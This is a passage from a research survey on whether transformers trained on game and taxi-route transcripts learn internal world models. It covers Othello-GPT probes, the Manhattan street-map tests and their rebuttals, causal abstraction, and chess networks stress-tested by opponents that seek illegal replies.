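Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicted how active the neuron would be from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, at most four per prediction. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the latest move, or which discs that move had flipped.

In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a line of discs that makes a particular move legal. The researchers can rewrite a tree's questions as a readable condition, such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine". They can also start from a condition and list the neurons that respond to it.

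A neuron may not matter to the network even if a tree predicts its activity well. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the outputs of the well-predicted neurons with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activity, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

A second experiment tested the content of the individual rules. For each of the 60 squares, the researchers chose two lines of three squares, either of which can make a move there legal. They set the neurons associated with one line, the target, to zero, then compared positions where only the target line made the move legal with positions where only the other line, the control, did.

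| Effect on the legal move | Target line, all 60 squares | Control line, all 60 squares | Target line, 48 outer squares | Control line, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Removing the neurons did more damage to the target line than to the control, so they do roughly what the trees describe. But on the target line, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about 70% of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting the same moves, which their method misses. They also mention work by Jim Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't work by local rules. The bag of heuristics is therefore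 an incomplete description of the network.

### Whether many local rules amount to the rules of Othello

A network can learn the full rule for which moves are legal on a given board as a bag of heuristics. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line. Counting each possible endpoint separately, an eight-by-eight board has 960 such lines for the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. If a network had a perfect detector for each line and allowed a move exactly when at least one of that move's detectors was active, its 960 local rules would together allow exactly the legal moves.

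The form of the rules inside the network doesn't matter for exact recovery, which concerns only the game that produced the transcripts. The general rule, unlike the list, would also work on a ten-by-ten board, but Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares.

If the network applied a single procedure to every line, a test of the rules in one corner would be good evidence about the others. With separate detectors, each line needs its own test, because a detector could be faulty without affecting anything else. Any faults are likely to be in lines that rarely matter, because training rarely corrects faults there.

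The decision trees have a related weakness on long lines. A line with three trapped discs involves five conditions: one for the empty square, three for the opponent's discs and one for the player's own disc at the end. A tree limited to four tests cannot check them all. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may poorly describe neurons with so many conditions. Their method therefore works best on short lines, which are also the easiest to test by watching the network play.

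Disc flips are harder to list as rules, because a disc's colour depends on the whole game. The individual rules are often wrong, as neuron 421 shows, and their combined result is right only if the other rules outweigh the errors. Even a complete list of these rules wouldn't show that their sum is correct after every legal sequence of moves. That would take a separate proof or a test of every sequence.

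### What happens when a move breaks the rules

The network does in fact make mistakes, and Cao and colleagues studied them. Their figure of 7.1 percent at move 58 needs some care. The caption of the graph describes it as the probability that the next move is illegal, but the appendix defines it differently. If p(t) is the probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move t, the graph shows

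1 − (1 − p(1))(1 − p(2)) … (1 − p(t))

This is the probability of at least one illegal move by move t, averaged over the games that have stayed legal so far. The network's top prediction is almost never illegal. But when the network generated 1,000 games by drawing each move from its own probabilities, 115 of them contained an illegal move. That is 11.5 percent of games but only about 0.2 percent of moves.

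Cao and colleagues also tested how the encoded board responds to a change in the input. In 1,000 positions, they compared a move that flipped exactly one disc with another legal move that left that disc alone. The probe's score for who owned the disc differed greatly between the two moves, in the direction the rules require. Because the two inputs differed only in that move, this is causal evidence that the network updates its board correctly in these cases.

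Their evidence about illegal moves is weaker. The linear probe for legality was right for 89 percent of moves. The probe that also distinguished the three kinds of violation was right for 78 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among its four labels.

After an illegal move, the activations tend to shift less than usual from one move to the next, and the detector that works without labelled violations relies on this pattern. It compares the shifts just before a move with those just after it, so it can classify a move only once the game has continued.

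Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores an illegal move above a legal one, was 0.68. The AUROC was 0.76 for moves that trap no opposing discs and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares.

The sparse autoencoder that raised the overall figure to about 0.75 turns the 512 activations into 8,192 features, of which roughly 220 are active at a time, and is trained to rebuild the activations from them. Training favours few active features because researchers hope that each will then stand for one recognisable property. This design, a gated sparse autoencoder, did best of the eight that Cao and colleagues compared. Autoencoders need no labels, so they might reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, but their features don't always match the properties that people know are there. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Huben that found,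 in its title's words, "only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT".

These figures fall far short of what a practical alarm would need. At the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, the detector without the autoencoder caught 66 percent of illegal moves but also flagged 32 percent of legal ones. If about 0.2 percent of moves are illegal, as in the games the network generated, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

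All the results on detecting illegal moves are also correlational, as the researchers acknowledge for their detector. They recorded the activations after the network had already received the illegal move. The results therefore show that activations differ between legal and illegal moves, but not that the network uses this difference in any prediction. To test whether it does, someone would have to change the activations along the directions for legality and see whether the predicted moves change.

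### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful intervention leaves open whether the proposed explanation is the only one that fits. The general theory behind such experiments is *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Let L be the network and H the simpler algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network if, for every intervention covered by the maps,

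τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

If we edit the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, we must get the same answer as when we translate the edit and run the algorithm with it. The Othello experiments test a special case in which the algorithm computes the legal moves from a board and the edit changes one square.

However, many maps and algorithms may satisfy the equation. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, one circuit takes four inputs, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether those two answers agree. Another circuit computes the first check and the final answer directly, without computing the second check. But the first check and the final answer together determine the second, so an invertible relabelling turns one circuit into the other. Whether the network "computes the second check"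 then depends on which relabellings we accept. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is represented.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler operations can be combined in several ways to compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

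The researchers first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR on its own, and found 85. For each part, they counted the ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that fitted the neurons' activity. There were 536 on average, or about 45,500 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

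The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped being statistically significant beyond four operations. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that performed this task.

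Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for predicting and controlling a network without being unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that differ in their underlying entities but make the same predictions. They doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, since that would mean rejecting an entirely different one because it uses one more neuron.

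Verification depends heavily on the number of inputs. XOR has only four, leaving aside the noise that the researchers added, so anyone can check them all. The competing explanations predict the same output for every input, so choosing the wrong one does no harm. Othello has far too many games to check. Two explanations of Othello-GPT could fit every game and edit that researchers have tried and still make different predictions about some rare position, with one predicting a legal move and the other an illegal one.

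### How much the mapping may do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the problem is even more serious if the map between network and algorithm may be arbitrarily complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as sentences or lists of moves can.
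- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem relies heavily on the second assumption, that every input leaves its own distinct trace in the activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then use each trace to look up whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. The third assumption lets the map turn any edited value into activations that produce the required output. The theorem covers interventions that replace a value with one that the algorithm or network would have computed from another input, which are the kind researchers normally use. Sutter and colleagues describe such a perfect map as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show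 that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

In their experiments, the researchers found flexible maps even for networks that don't solve the task. One task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and outputs the other person's name. The researchers trained maps between this algorithm and several Pythia language models. They scored each map by how often the network's output matched the algorithm's after an intervention.

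Nonlinear maps gave a perfect match for untrained models of every size, with parameters that were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map also gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map's match improved roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

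This supports the usual reply, which is to restrict the maps. With linear maps, the theorem no longer applies, and a successful match is again evidence about the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps of limited size. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction does not justify requiring linearity, and there is good evidence that some networks encode some properties nonlinearly. They find the linear results more believable but say they cannot justify this formally. A linear map sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so even linear maps may add something that isn't in the network. Restricting the maps to linear ones can also hide an encoding that exists. In Othello, linear probes seemed to fail until someone thought of the labels "mine" and "yours".

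Testing generalisation is another way to tell a real match from an artificial one. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and found that the match was poor on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to accept.

By this standard, the edits to Othello-GPT are much better evidence than the matches in random language models. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's after an intervention. Li and colleagues trained their probes only to identify the contents of squares in ordinary games, not to produce the right moves after an edit. They chose settings such as the starting layer by comparing results, but this leaves far less room to fit the desired result than training a whole map does. After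 the edits, the network still predicted the right moves, including on boards that no legal game can reach.

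## Manhattan taxi routes: one network, two opposite verdicts

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on routes through Manhattan and concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues reported that the same network contains a "highly faithful internal map". Vafa and colleagues judged the network by its outputs, while Beckmann and colleagues read and edited its activations, much as others had done with Othello-GPT. Their measurements are largely compatible, so the two groups disagree mostly about what the measurements mean.

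### The routes

New York's taxi regulator has published where rides began and ended, but not the routes in between. Vafa and colleagues took Manhattan rides from early 2014, matched the end points to the nearest intersections on a digital street map, and constructed routes between them. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each leading in one direction from one intersection to the next. Every street has one of eight compass labels, such as N or SW, and no intersection has two exits with the same label. A typical intersection has two exits.

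A transcript consists of the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions and a marker for the end of the ride. It does not give the positions of intersections or list the streets. The end marker is legal only at the destination, so the state is the pair of current intersection and destination. There are 4,580² such pairs, or nearly 21 million.

The researchers built three data sets and trained a separate network on each:

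- *Shortest paths* contains the shortest route for each ride, 2.9 million routes in all.
- *Noisy shortest paths* contains the shortest routes after the researchers had lengthened the streets at random, as traffic might, in 50 different ways. It has 31 million routes.
- *Random walks* contains 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take random legal exits for 3 to 100 moves. These routes use only the street map, not the taxi rides.

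The shortest-path network has 12 layers and 89 million parameters, and the other two have 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96 to 99 percent of the three networks' routes were valid, and 97 percent of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest.

### States defined by what can follow

Vafa and colleagues based their tests on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. Two histories belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The theorem states that a finite automaton can describe the rules if and only if the number of groups is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

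Suppose a town has four intersections in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with two-way streets between neighbours, and every ride starts at 1. The histories E and EEW both end at 2, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The history EE ends at 3. Intersections 2 and 3 both have exits east and west, so no single next move distinguishes them. The continuation EE does, because it is legal from 2, where it leads to 4, but illegal from 3, where the second move would run off the end of the street. The legal histories therefore form four groups, one for each intersection, and the illegal histories form a fifth, the reject state.

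The states in this example are defined entirely by what can follow each history, without coordinates or labels. A tester who knows the true map can therefore check a network's states from its outputs alone. The network could fail either by treating E and EEW as different states although they lead to the same place, or by treating E and EE as the same state although they lead to different places.

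### Compression and distinction

The *compression* test checks for the first kind of failure and the *distinction* test for the second. Let W(q) be the set of continuations that the true map allows from state q. Let M(s) be the set that the network allows after route s, meaning those in which it assigns every token a probability above a threshold ε. X \ Y is everything in X that is not in Y.

Now take two routes, s₁ and s₂, that lead to states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary, B_W(q₁, q₂), contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at their last move. In the small town, B_W(2, 3) contains EE, along with longer sequences such as EWEE. The network's boundary, B_M(s₁, s₂), is the same thing for the continuations that the network allows. Vafa and colleagues compare the two boundaries with two scores:

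precision = |B_M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_M(s₁, s₂)|

recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

The distinction test uses routes to different states and reports two scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of differences in the network's predictions that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that appear in those predictions.

The compression test compares the network's predictions after two routes to the same state. Because the state is the same, W(q₁) \ W(q₂) is empty, so a pair of routes gets a precision of 0 if the predictions differ and 1 if they don't. The compression score is therefore the share of pairs whose predictions match.

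Nobody can list every continuation that a transformer allows, so the researchers sampled them. For a compression pair, they chose a state and found two routes of equal length that lead to it. They generated 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether every token also had a probability above 0.01 after the other. The pair failed if even one token fell below that threshold.

This standard is demanding because thirty continuations of 70 moves contain 2,100 tokens. If failures on different tokens were independent, the network would have to pass on about 99.97 percent of tokens for even half of the pairs to pass.

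Neither test is enough alone. The uniform guesser from cumulative Connect-4 allows the same moves after every history, so it would pass every compression test but have a distinction recall of 0. Beckmann and colleagues saw a similar result in a real network very early in training. It scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8 percent of its rides kept to the streets.

### What the tests found

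| Training routes | Top next turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for legal turns are rounded, and none of the networks was perfect, but by that measure and by the probe, all three seem to have learned the map. The new tests show clear differences between them. The random-walk network almost always distinguishes different places, but half of the time its predictions differ after two routes to the same place. Those predictions differ only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues compared single next moves, this network's compression score was 100 percent.

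The meaning of a low score depends on the network. In a random walk, the probability of each next turn depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. Both routes in a compression pair have the same length, so a perfect predictor of random walks would give the same probabilities after both and pass every time. The score of 0.50 therefore reflects real prediction errors.

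But a perfect predictor of shortest paths would assign almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. It would score badly on distinction recall even with a perfect map, because the test counts every legal turn.

The scores also depend on the threshold. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with smaller samples and different values of ε. For the random-walk network they found:

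| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A lower threshold allows more continuations after both routes, which improves compression. If it is too low, illegal moves also count as allowed, which hides real differences between places. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network's world model is incoherent at every threshold. The network never passes all three tests perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.0001 it comes much closer than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

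To make the errors visible, the researchers drew the map implied by 6,400 routes that the random-walk network had generated. They kept the real intersections and followed each route along real streets as far as possible. When a route took an exit that doesn't exist, they added a street of at most half a mile, ending wherever the rest of the route could continue longest. The resulting map has streets that are labelled northwest but run east, and others that would need flyovers.

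As a control, Vafa and colleagues changed one random turn in some correct routes, so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the network's map did, so isolated wrong turns can't explain the network's strange map. The network may have a wrong internal map, or it may have the right map but the wrong position on it. In the second case, its next turns would fit the streets around another intersection, and the map-drawing procedure might add a long false street to that intersection.

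The researchers also tested the networks with detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it rated least likely, always leaving some way to reach the destination. When they replaced a tenth of the moves, the shortest-path network's success rate fell from 99 to 6 percent. The random-walk network still succeeded 93 percent of the time when they replaced half the moves, but only 51 percent when they replaced three quarters.

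### Championship and random games of Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random ones.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Detours gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network finished 5 percent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 percent for the other network.

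Vafa and colleagues' statement that the two networks scored about equally on the older measures is only roughly true. Li and colleagues found that the top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time for the championship network and 0.01 percent for the other. Their best two-layer probe misread 9.4 percent of squares in the championship network and 1.7 percent in the other. The older measures gave the same ranking as the newer ones, but they made the weaker network look much better than it was.

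The gap between the two networks could come from the style of play or the number of training games. Experts avoid most legal moves, which may make the rules harder to learn from their games, but the championship network also had only about 112,000 training games, compared with 20 million random ones. An opening may also be evidence about the players, so two openings that lead to the same board could justify different predictions. Even a perfect predictor of championship games might therefore fail the compression test.

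The Manhattan networks trained on noisy shortest paths and random walks offer a better comparison because they have the same design. The noisy-shortest-path network did far worse, even though it processed about 8.4 billion tokens in five passes over its data and the random-walk network processed only 4.7 billion in a single pass. The amount of training is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Random walks visit many situations that sensible routes never do, such as being three streets past the destination and heading the wrong way.

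### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues examined the large random-walk network. For each intersection v, they averaged the network's activations over many rides through it, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction u_v. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was at least 90 percent accurate for 99.6 percent of intersections.

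They then edited the position. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination. Let T be another intersection that is also one move from the destination, but by a different turn. The researchers changed the activations h at layer 11 to

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

and recorded the network's next choice. In 93 percent of 200 cases, it chose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8 percent of cases when they used random intersections instead. As in Othello, the network uses the position that it encodes.

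A map also needs streets, so Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network encodes them by training linear probes to predict which intersection each turn would lead to. At intersections left out of the fitting, the probes were right for 89.2 percent of legal turns. Probes for the current intersection, fitted in the same way, were right 99.3 percent of the time. The evidence for a highly faithful map is therefore stronger for the intersections than for the streets between them, although the probes may have missed some streets that the network does encode.

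The network also encodes the direction of the destination, and the researchers call this encoding a goal compass. When they removed it, nearly all moves stayed legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent. Making legal turns and heading toward the destination are evidently separate abilities in this network, and a test that counts completed routes measures both.

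### How a network can lose its place on a good map

The network's activations at each layer have 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other. To encode more than 4,500 intersections, the network has to use overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. The directions overlap more than they need to, since 90 percent of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other intersection direction is 48 degrees.

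This can cause errors because a signal along one direction also registers along similar ones. If the signal for the true intersection has strength w, a neighbouring direction at 48 degrees gets a reading of w × cos 48°, or about 0.67w, so the true intersection leads by only 0.33w. When Beckmann and colleagues repaired weak signals, they raised them to 509, which gives a lead of about 170. In one common type of failure, a similar direction became the strongest and an illegal move followed. The median signal in those cases was 244, which gives a lead of only about 80. Noise typically adds or subtracts 50 or more along any one direction, and thousands of directions compete, so a wrong intersection can easily get the highest reading.

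Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar directions. The network can also recover the correct position from the activations at earlier moves.

The serious errors happen mostly in situations that training rarely covered. The destination was typically 9 moves from the origin in the random walks used for training, but 32 in the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. These longer rides are often still far from the destination after many moves. States with at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 to go make up 0.1 percent of ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of the longer ones, but they account for 57 percent of the illegal moves. This is good evidence against a wrong map, which should also produce errors at the same intersections on short rides.

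Beckmann and colleagues also tested this explanation by intervention. Just before an illegal move, they removed the noise from the encoded position and kept the signal for the true intersection. This cut the probability assigned to illegal moves by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure.

### Why pairs fail the compression test

Vafa and colleagues interpret a failed pair as the model not recognising that two routes lead to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs, 94 of which failed. In all 146, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection.

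They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination:

| Moves to destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

The two routes were the same in every row, yet the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The number of tokens to check explains only part of the drop. Across the last three rows, the continuations hardly change in length, but compression falls from 0.70 to 0.17 as illegal moves become more common. The test seems to measure how well the network handles the rest of the ride at least as much as whether it has merged the two routes at the start.

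Finally, the researchers strengthened the position signal throughout the tests by adding the direction of the true intersection to the activations at layer 11 after each move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success with adversarial detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Their detour baseline of 63.1 percent, measured on a larger sample, was higher than the 51 percent reported in 2024.

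### How far the reply succeeds

These experiments undermine the inference that strange outputs mean a strange internal map, but they don't show that the network has recovered the rules. Exact recovery depends only on outputs, so the network falls short of it whatever its activations contain, and an impossible direction is useless to a passenger even if the network encodes the street correctly.

The repair is also partial. It closed about two thirds of the gap to perfect legality, but only about a third of the gap in compression and a quarter in the detour test. The remaining failures may have the same cause and need a better edit, or they may have causes that nobody has found. The edit also depends on knowing the taxi's true position, which the researchers worked out from the real street map. It shows that the network can use a stronger signal than it can reliably produce by itself.

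Correct decoding at the end of both routes is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the decoder picks the nearest intersection and ignores everything else in the activations. Two routes can decode to the same intersection and still leave different traces, and the network uses such traces. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the encoded positions at all earlier moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent on rides of about 30 moves. The compression test may therefore be detecting a real difference between the two histories that the decoder ignores.

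The defence also applies only to networks trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode just 12.7 percent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1 percent in the noisy-shortest-path network by the same method. Their street probes were right for 23.5 and 12.2 percent of turns, respectively.

The method accounts for some of this weakness. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe found the current intersection 92.3 percent of the time, close to the 91 percent that Vafa and colleagues had reported, compared with 53.9 percent for the nearest average. But edits along the probe's directions redirected the taxi in only 20.5 percent of cases, so the probe could read much more than the network appeared to use. The original verdict that the map is poor still looks right for these two networks.

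Someone who wants to fix a network has the most reason to know whether its map is bad or it uses a good map badly. Correcting a bad map takes better information about the streets. If the network loses its position, it may only need training on long rides, or a training method that makes it track its position better.

### Training a network to predict its own next state

Ordinary next-token training doesn't require a network to summarise the past, because a transformer can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a requirement that encourages such a summary. Let h_t be the network's final-layer activations after token t, and let x_{t+1} be the next token. A small second network, f, has to predict the next activations from these two alone:

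ĥ_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})

Training then minimises

next-token loss + λ₁ × distance(ĥ_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) + λ₂ × KL

KL measures how much the token probabilities computed from ĥ_{t+1} differ from those computed from h_{t+1}, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. After training, the main network works without f.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, h_t contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This is because one can start from h_t alone, compute the probabilities of the next token, choose a token, use f to compute the next activations, and repeat these steps to the end of the sequence.

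This property, called a *belief state*, guarantees that h_t keeps everything important, but h_t may also keep unimportant information, since a complete copy of the history would qualify too. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that two routes to the same place produce the same activations, although making f simple probably pushes the network toward doing so.

On the random walks through Manhattan, the new objective raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the success rate with random detours from 85 to 95 percent. A network trained to predict several future tokens also reached 95 percent, with a compression score of 0.64. All these scores are for destinations at most 50 moves away, while Vafa and colleagues allowed up to 100. Distance strongly affects compression, so the shorter limit probably explains much of why these compression scores are higher than the original 0.50.

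Beckmann and colleagues put the released networks through the original tests:

| Random-walk network | Passes over the data | Rides without an illegal move | Success with adversarial detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, next token only | 1 | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| 88 million parameters, next token only | 6 | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| 88 million parameters, next token and next activations | 6 | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

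Most of the improvement in legality and detours came with the smaller network and its longer training. The new objective added little to either, but it had a clearer effect on the activations. The street probes' accuracy rose from 81.9 to 94.8 percent, and the share of moves where a wrong intersection had the strongest signal fell from 0.56 to 0.24 percent.

The table also complicates the reply to Vafa and colleagues. The small next-token network made far fewer illegal moves than the large one and lost its position about a third as often, yet their compression scores were the same. If the compression score mainly measured lost positions, the small network should have scored higher. Something besides lost positions must make the predictions differ after two routes to the same place.

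Changing the training objective also brought only small gains on shortest paths. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks on these routes to predict up to eight tokens ahead. They also trained the activations used for each later prediction to be closer to those the network produces after receiving the intervening moves. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.143. With random detours on one percent of moves, success rose from 69 to 73 percent, while distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

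Zhong and colleagues explain how predicting further ahead can introduce errors. Suppose the training data contain only the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. A network that must predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. In a small linear model, this also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. In larger networks trained on artificial street plans, the probability of such illegal shortcuts rose with the prediction horizon, though it stayed near one in ten thousand. Matching the later activations reduced this probability, but not to the level of ordinary next-token training.

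## Chess: searching for games that make the model break the rules

The rules of chess are as exact as a street map but much more varied. The six kinds of pieces move in different ways, a player in check must escape it, and the right to castle depends on earlier moves. In most of the experiments below, a network receives each move only as a starting and an ending square, without the name of the piece. For example, e2e4 moves whatever stands on e2 to e4.

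### Early evidence that networks track the board

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a network on 200,000 games and used this notation to test it. They gave it a game of 51 to 100 moves followed by a starting square, and checked whether the ending square it predicted was legal for the piece standing there. It was legal 97.7 percent of the time for the piece the player moved next, and 91.9 percent of the time for other pieces that could move. They trained another network with a letter for the type of piece added to some of the moves. They could then enter a letter, such as N for knight, and check whether the network predicted the square of a piece of that type that could move. It did so at least 99.6 percent of the time.

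In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, to predict each game one character at a time. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time. All 100 games in a sample differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating memorised games. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with about 75 percent for probes on an untrained network.

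Both studies measured legality in large samples of play where nobody was trying to cause an error. Balogh and Jelasity instead gave their networks an opponent that tried to make them play an illegal move.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

In their experiments, a program plays White and the network plays Black. The program may play only legal moves, and it succeeds if the network's most probable reply breaks the rules. After a game s, it chooses the legal move a that maximises some score f:

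a* = argmax f(sa), over all a in T(s)

The strongest attack, the illegal-move oracle, uses the score

f(sa) = max M(b | sa), over all b not in T(sa)

M(b | sa) is the probability that the network assigns to reply b after move a. The program tries each of White's legal moves, runs the network on the resulting game, discards the legal replies, and records the highest remaining probability. If the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 2 percent after one move and 35 percent after a second, the program plays the second, even if that loses White's queen.

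Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, put the usual number of legal moves in a position at about 30, so each turn requires about 30 trials. Balogh and Jelasity's oracle took 10 to 20 times as long as attacks that run the network once per turn. They compared it with four other ways of choosing White's moves:

- *Random play* picks any legal move.
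- *The network's own choice* is the legal move that the network considers most probable for White.
- *The detour attack*, which Vafa and colleagues had used on taxi routes, picks the legal move that the network considers least probable.
- *The board-state attack* picks the move after which a probe makes the largest error in reading the board.

### Twenty-four networks under attack

Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on six data sets. Three were sets of 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three were 500,000 high-quality games from a collection called Millionbase, 8 million games in which the chess program Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

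They trained four networks on each set. One learned ordinary next-token prediction. Another learned to give equal probability to every legal next token instead of predicting the actual one. The remaining two combined these methods with a probe that learned to read the board during training. Producing the legal-move targets and the probe's board labels required applying the rules of chess, so only the six ordinary networks learned from transcripts alone.

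The table shows results for the large data sets and excludes the networks that also had board labels. In each of 1,000 games, the attack began after ten opening moves from the training data, counting each player's turn as a separate move. The oracle in the table is a variant that adds up the probabilities of illegal replies instead of taking the highest.

| Training games | Training target | Legal moves on test games | Failed against random play | Failed against the oracle |
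|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | Next token | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 million random | All legal tokens | 99.85% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 8 million Stockfish | Next token | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 8 million Stockfish | All legal tokens | 99.91% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | Next token | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |
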